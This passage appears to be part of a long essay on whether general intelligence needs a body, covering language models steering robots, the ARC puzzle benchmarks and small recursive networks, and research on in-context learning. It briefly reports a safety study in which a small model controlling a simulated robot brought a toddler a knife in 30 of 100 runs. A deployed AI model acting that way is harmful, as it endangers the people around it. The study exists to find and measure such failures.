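GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes on the other six tasks. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack. None put any laundry into the washing machine.

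Language models may contribute less to the walking than they appear to. The chat models that steered robots badly when controlling them directly in Anthropic's earlier tests could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance. Robot makers normally supply such a controller for balance and steps, and engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning in a simulated body. A language model that directs where a humanoid walks can therefore depend on another network's embodied training, somewhat as the human cortex depends on the brainstem and spinal cord.

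Other comparisons also show that language models have improved quickly, but they differ on whether these models have overtaken specialised robot models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every dedicated robot model in its index. On five long-running benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

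In an October contest called RoboColiseum, four language models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one episode, a model recognised a cooking pot but tried to pick it up awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

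The model's training text must have included many sentences about pots and their handles, so it had probably learned the relevant fact but failed to use it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with more serious consequences. The researchers gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then through the camera of a simulated robot. In writing, the models almost always behaved safely. As robots, they often misunderstood what was around them, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the result illustrates Harnad's worry that a model can use the word "knife" correctly in every sentence and still fail to apply it to the object in front of it.

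### Does intelligence have to start from a body?

The humanoid test is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't have to start with learning through a body. Astra, which had learned mainly from text and images and then from tasks on computers, learned to operate an unfamiliar body after five practice episodes. It failed completely at the laundry task but had at least some success with the abacus, which would be unexpected if people's concepts were useless to a mind that hadn't acquired them through movement.

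Two facts weaken the evidence. Developers don't publish everything they train their models on, so Astra may also have learned from robot recordings or simulations. And people with bodies wrote the text, so a model trained on millions of descriptions of pouring, lifting and falling learns from embodied experience second-hand.

The pattern of successes also supports a weaker claim for embodiment, that some physical skills may require practice with a body, or at least a great many recordings of such practice. The models did best on tasks where they could work out the answer in advance and carry it out with a few precise movements. They did worst where they had to keep soft or awkward objects under control throughout. Someone putting a shirt into a washing machine constantly adjusts her grip as the cloth shifts, and she could not easily write down how. Specialised robot models struggle with some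 of the same jobs even after extensive practice, so the difficulty isn't limited to systems that were first trained on text.

The results partly fit the idea that a network which acquired a general algorithm elsewhere should master a new body quickly, because Astra's notes and code from five episodes carried over to new scenes. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that writing programs is useful for controlling robots and Astra is very good at it.

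None of this tests the claim that a large network trained mainly through a body, from the start, would become generally intelligent. Each of the main systems departs from that description somewhere:

| | Main source of training | Who chose the actions during training |
|---|---|---|
| AdA | More than a century of play in a simulated body | The agent |
| SIMA 2 | Text and images, then video games | People, then the agent |
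| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours of object handling | Mostly people |
| V-JEPA 2 | A million hours of video, then 62 hours of robot recordings | People in the videos, then whoever or whatever moved the recorded robots |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Text and images, then demonstrations, video and simulation | Mostly people |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Text and images, then tasks on computers | The model, but without a body |

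AdA comes closest to testing whether a large network with embodied training is enough. It started with random weights and learned by acting until it could pick up new tasks quickly. It improved with a larger network, more memory and more varied training, as supporters of scale would predict. But even its largest version had only 533 million weights, and the brain has nearly 190,000 times as many synapses. Its simulated world, XLand, contained only a few kinds of coloured shape and no conversation. Nobody could have become generally intelligent by growing up there, so AdA's limits are not evidence that embodied training fails.

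A proper test would need a much larger network and a world rich enough to learn from, with objects that bend, spill and break, and other agents that talk, teach and have their own goals. The network would have to choose its own actions for roughly the equivalent of a whole childhood. Simulating cloth and liquids accurately takes a lot of computation, and simulating parents is even harder. A language model could play the parents, but the learner would then again be getting its ideas from human text. Real robots don't need a simulation, but gathering that much experience would take them years.

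Companies have little commercial reason to train a large network through embodied experience alone, because starting from text is cheaper and already works. The claim that such training is enough is therefore likely to remain untested for some time, even if it is true. If a text-trained model reached general intelligence first, the experiment would be less urgent, but its result would still be unknown.

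## Puzzles that demand a new rule each time

GPT-6.2 Astra quickly learned to operate a humanoid body, but only after training on more text and images than a person could take in over a lifetime. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough preparation can produce almost any skill. He designed a set of puzzles, each with a different rule, so that preparation would help as little as possible.

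### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. Suppose Ana and Ben take up chess knowing the same things, and Ana plays as well after 50 games as Ben does after 500. By this definition Ana is more intelligent, at least at chess, although they now play equally well.

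Chollet measured how far a task departs from its training examples by its generalisation difficulty,

GD = H(S | T) / H(S).

Here T is the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that turns T into S. If T already works on the test, GD is close to 0. If T doesn't help at all, GD is 1. A system's intelligence is then, roughly, the average over many tasks of GD/(P + E), where P and E are the amounts of relevant information in its built-in knowledge and its experience. Nobody can compute these quantities or Legg and Hutter's formula exactly. Legg and Hutter's formula scores performance regardless of how a system achieved it, while Chollet's gives a lower score the more built-in knowledge and experience the system needed.

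Chollet also rejects Ruthenis's view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He thinks intelligence, including human intelligence, comes in degrees and always applies to some range of tasks. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write.

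### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has about three examples, each a pair of coloured grids from before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. This small puzzle is modelled on one of his. R is a red square, B is a blue square and a dot is an empty square.

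```
Example 1        Example 2        Test

. . . . .        . . B . .        . . . . . . .
R . . . B        . . . . .        B . . . . R R
. . . . .        . . . . .        . . . . . . .
                 . . R . .

becomes          becomes          becomes ?

. . . . .        . . B . .
. . . R B        . . R . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
                 . . . . .
```

In the first example the red square moves three places to the right, so the rule might be "move three places right". The second example rules that out, because there the red square moves two places up. In both cases, however, it stops when it touches the blue square. "Move toward blue until you touch it" fits both examples. In the test the red shape is two squares wide and lies to the right of the blue one, so it should slide left as a single piece:

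```
. . . . . . .
B R R . . . .
. . . . . . .
```

Neither example contained a move to the left or a shape of two squares. The solver needs the ideas of an object, movement and contact, which resemble the expectations Spelke attributes to infants. Chollet limited the puzzles to such ideas, plus small numbers, simple geometry and purposeful movement, so that nobody would need language or schooling to solve them.

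### Why Chollet expected scale to fail

Chollet argued that developers can make a program more skilled by giving it more training data. He imagined a program that stores every situation it has seen along with a good response, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game without understanding anything. He thought deep networks of the time worked in much the same way. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after 45,000 years of simulated play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

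More data of the same kind doesn't help when every puzzle has a new rule. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning method, including deep learning, could make meaningful progress on ARC, though he left open whether later methods derived from deep learning might generalise better. He proposed giving a program the basic ideas of objects, numbers and geometry and having it search for combinations of these that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. This put him close to those who think intelligence needs a particular algorithm, but unlike most of them, he published a test that could prove him wrong.

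For almost five years the results favoured Chollet, even though language models grew enormously in that time. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to a statement of his that Willison (2024) quotes.

### The jump to o3

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the ARC puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called this a "genuine breakthrough" and more than brute force. It was published by ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run contests on the puzzles. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. It had also trained the model on ARC's public practice puzzles, which exist for that purpose, but the test puzzles had different rules.

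Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) reports that o3's cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. A second setting used 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5 percent, a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. If the price rose in proportion, that setting cost nearly $2,900 for each puzzle, which most people can solve in minutes.

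Chollet was right that enlarging models trained to predict text would not be enough, at least at the sizes companies had reached. But o3 was still a large network trained by gradient descent, with no special built-in language for describing objects and shapes. It improved because OpenAI changed the tasks it was trained on and how long it could work on an answer. Those are changes of method, but much smaller ones than the undiscovered algorithm some people expect.

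### ARC-AGI-2 and a contest on small computers

In 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set whose puzzles often combine several rules. At first, no system scored above 5 percent. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2 percent, according to a table by IntuitionLabs.

ARC Prize also runs a contest in which programs must work offline on limited hardware, which excludes the largest models. The best entry in 2025 scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25 percent and that four teams passed the 85 percent target.

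*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry built on an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on four graphics cards. Several copies of the model write small programs that transform the grids, and test them on the examples. Another process then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Its method is close to the program search that Chollet proposed in 2019, except that a trained network supplies the ideas he expected people to build in. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

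A search program without a neural network can also solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that looks for short rules using hand-written ideas about objects and shapes. It scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles, at a cost of a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combining it with the network that won the 2025 contest raised the score to 31.53 percent, higher than either achieved alone.

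### Games without instructions

Companies can train their models on large numbers of imitation puzzles, which makes fixed puzzles a weaker test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives this as a reason for replacing them with games. In these games, released in March 2026, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player uses on each level with the number used by people new to the game.

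Language models scored poorly at first. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a hand-written program that explored systematically without learning and beat them on a preview of the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the full test was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. Scores then rose within weeks. The table gives ARC Prize's percentages for September and Faisal's for December.

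| | Keeps only notes it chooses to write | Keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The columns differ only in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Under the standard harness, a model loses its earlier reasoning except for any notes it made. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep that reasoning and condense it if it grew too long. No leading model had previously got past the game's first level.

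The gap shows that learning depends on memory as well as on a network's weights, as it did for AdA. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the gap as a reason to discount the higher score, which goes too far. The harness gives the model no information about the game, and a person who forgot her own thoughts after every move would do badly too.

A harness can also supply a method. Zeng's team had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 to 95.35 percent without any change to its weights. Because people had supplied the procedure, this was good evidence in July for the view that general intelligence needs a specific algorithm. That evidence was weaker by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*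 reports that Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning. OpenAI had evidently trained a model that came up with much of the method itself, whether through greater scale, practice on similar games or something else.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Under the standard harness, it cost less to run with more reasoning because it wasted far fewer moves. It scored 62.7 percent for $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6 percent for $48,090 at the medium setting.

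By this measure, Astra learns a new game more efficiently than people do. However, ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the new game, while Chollet's formula also counts what a system learned before the test.

### Very small networks that revise their answers

Some very small networks have done well on ARC. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights and was not trained on text. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* describes a design that borrows from ideas about the brain. A fast module does detailed work while a slower one guides it, and an outer loop runs both again to improve the result.

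In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced this to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with about 7 million weights in a network f of two layers. It keeps a draft answer y and a page of working z, both stored as lists of numbers. Given a puzzle x, it repeats two steps:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times,
y ← f(y, z), once.

The network updates its working from the puzzle and the current draft, then uses the working to write a better draft. One pass through these steps runs the two-layer network seven times. Three passes make one round, and there can be up to 16 rounds, so the calculation can be 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers deep. In training, the program compares the draft with the right answer after every round, so the network learns to improve a draft rather than produce an answer in one go.

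TRM scored 45 percent on the original ARC puzzles and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-3, which is 25,000 times as large, had scored zero. These results seem to show that design matters more than size, and HRM's results at first seemed to show that a brain-like hierarchy works well.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize tested which part of HRM was responsible for its results. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32 percent on the original set and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a score ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. Replacing the hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. The outer loop, which repeatedly revises the answer, mattered much more, especially during training. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, reports that on Sudoku, running eight identical layers repeatedly also worked about as well as HRM's two modules.

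ARC Prize also found that training on one puzzle did little to help HRM solve another. HRM trained on the test puzzles' own examples, and most of its score came from memorising how to solve those particular puzzles. TRM works similarly. Each puzzle has an identifying label, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that accuracy fell to zero when the label was blank or wrong. TRM also gained little from revising its answer during the test, since it reached most of its accuracy in the first step. Voting among 1,000 attempts at altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points.

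Even the repeated revision may be unnecessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small, plain transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, and it matched HRM and TRM on the public puzzles. Like them, it learned from the examples of the test puzzles. These networks all change their weights to suit each new set of puzzles, which is a legitimate way to learn a rule from a few examples. Their results are good evidence that a puzzle of this kind doesn't require a huge network, but they aren't evidence of a missing algorithm, since gradient descent does the learning in all of them.

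### What a high score leaves open

TRM solved 45 percent of the ARC puzzles, but it can't follow a recipe or learn a card game, as a person with that score could. Chollet had expected a human-level solver to be capable of a wide range of tasks that people can demonstrate with a few examples, though he called this highly speculative. He based it partly on the fact that people's scores on such puzzles predict how well they do at other mental tasks. That correlation holds among people because they share a general way of learning, but a machine may solve the puzzles another way, as Chollet had pointed out about chess.

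*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the tests may measure aptitude for only one class of abstract puzzle. A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver understands the rule well enough to use it, so *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether the skill carries over to closely related problems.

Astra and Fable can do much besides puzzles, so this criticism affects them less than TRM. Still, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. ARC games last minutes, give a clear signal of success and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. ARC Prize now plans a fourth test for early 2027, aimed at problems that require an idea nobody has had before.

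### A network that learned how to learn a grammar

The leading language models solve the games with their weights fixed. Frieder's system, for instance, stores what it discovers about a game in its input and in files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Training must therefore have already given the network a procedure for learning new rules. Smaller experiments show how training can do this.

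In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because people build thoughts out of reusable parts. They doubted that neural networks did this, except by imitating a system of symbols. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found evidence for that doubt in 2018, when they trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice" but taught them "jump" only on its own. The networks almost always failed on "jump twice".

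In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that a standard transformer could learn this skill with a different kind of practice. They first gave 25 people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles. "Dax" meant red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Other words were operations, so "dax fep" meant red red red, and "wif blicket dax" meant green red green. After 14 examples, people had to interpret new phrases. Someone who had learned that "zup" meant yellow should answer "zup fep" with yellow yellow yellow, though she had never seen the two words together.

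The network practised on 100,000 such problems, each with a different grammar. "Dax" might be red in one and an operation in the next, so the only strategy that worked every time was to infer the meanings from the examples supplied. Lake and Baroni then fixed the weights and gave the network the problem people had been given, which was new to it. It answered correctly about 82 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for people. It also made similar mistakes, but this is less impressive because the researchers had put human-like mistakes into some of its practice answers.

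The experiment refutes the claim that an ordinary network cannot combine words systematically. The network had only about 1.4 million weights, so its size does not explain its success. But Lake and Baroni chose the practice problems to teach exactly this skill, and the skill did not extend far beyond them. The network failed every time on a standard test that required longer outputs than any it had practised. It also practised on 100,000 invented languages, which no child does, so children must acquire the skill some other way.

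### Is in-context learning a form of gradient descent?

Other researchers have tried to work out what procedure a network has learned, usually on problems much simpler than grammars, such as fitting a straight line. The input holds several pairs of x and y values and one new x, and the network must predict the matching y. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers on millions of these problems, each with a different line, and the transformers became about as accurate as the best standard statistical method.

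Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in the same year that such a transformer carries out gradient descent inside itself. Suppose the prediction is w · x and w starts at 0. With N examples and a step size η, one step of gradient descent gives the new question x the prediction

(η/N) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

This is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how well its xᵢ matches the new x. A transformer's attention also adds up earlier information, weighted by how well it matches the current input. A simplified attention layer can therefore perform exactly one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can perform several.

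Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), where y is twice x, the correct answer at x = 3 is 6. With η/N = 0.1, the first step predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The next steps predict 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. The transformer's weights never change, and w exists only in its activity and disappears when the input is removed. Von Oswald's team found that the simplified transformers they trained made almost the same predictions as this calculation.

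Critics doubt that the result applies to real language models. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the proofs use simplified attention and networks trained only on problems of this type. In a real language model, they found that in-context learning and gradient descent behaved differently. For example, reordering the examples can change a language model's output, but it doesn't change the result of ordinary gradient descent over all the examples at once. Deqing Fu and colleagues found that even on straight-line problems, transformers approached the answer much faster than gradient descent does. They behaved more like a version of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error.

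Some in-context learning may not be learning at all. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels, such as "positive" for a hostile film review, and accuracy barely fell. The models seem to have used the examples to identify a familiar task rather than to learn a rule from the labels. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels and found that larger models followed the reversal while small ones mostly didn't. The ability to learn a rule that contradicts previous training appears to depend partly on scale.

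Whether a network learns a general method can also depend on how varied its training is. Allan Raventós and colleagues varied how many different lines a transformer trained on. When there were few, it learned to pick the closest line from its training. Above a certain number, it learned a general method that also worked for new lines, although its size and learning algorithm were the same.

The critics have a good case against equating in-context learning with gradient descent, but it does little to support the view that a large network can't acquire a better learning algorithm. If a network trained by gradient descent uses something closer to Newton's method, it has acquired a faster procedure than the one that trained it. This is a very small example of what the middle position requires. A network that fits lines or decodes invented words is still far from the planner Ruthenis describes,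 and nobody has traced how Astra learns the rules of a game. It may use one general procedure for every game, or many narrower ones that its training happened to cover.
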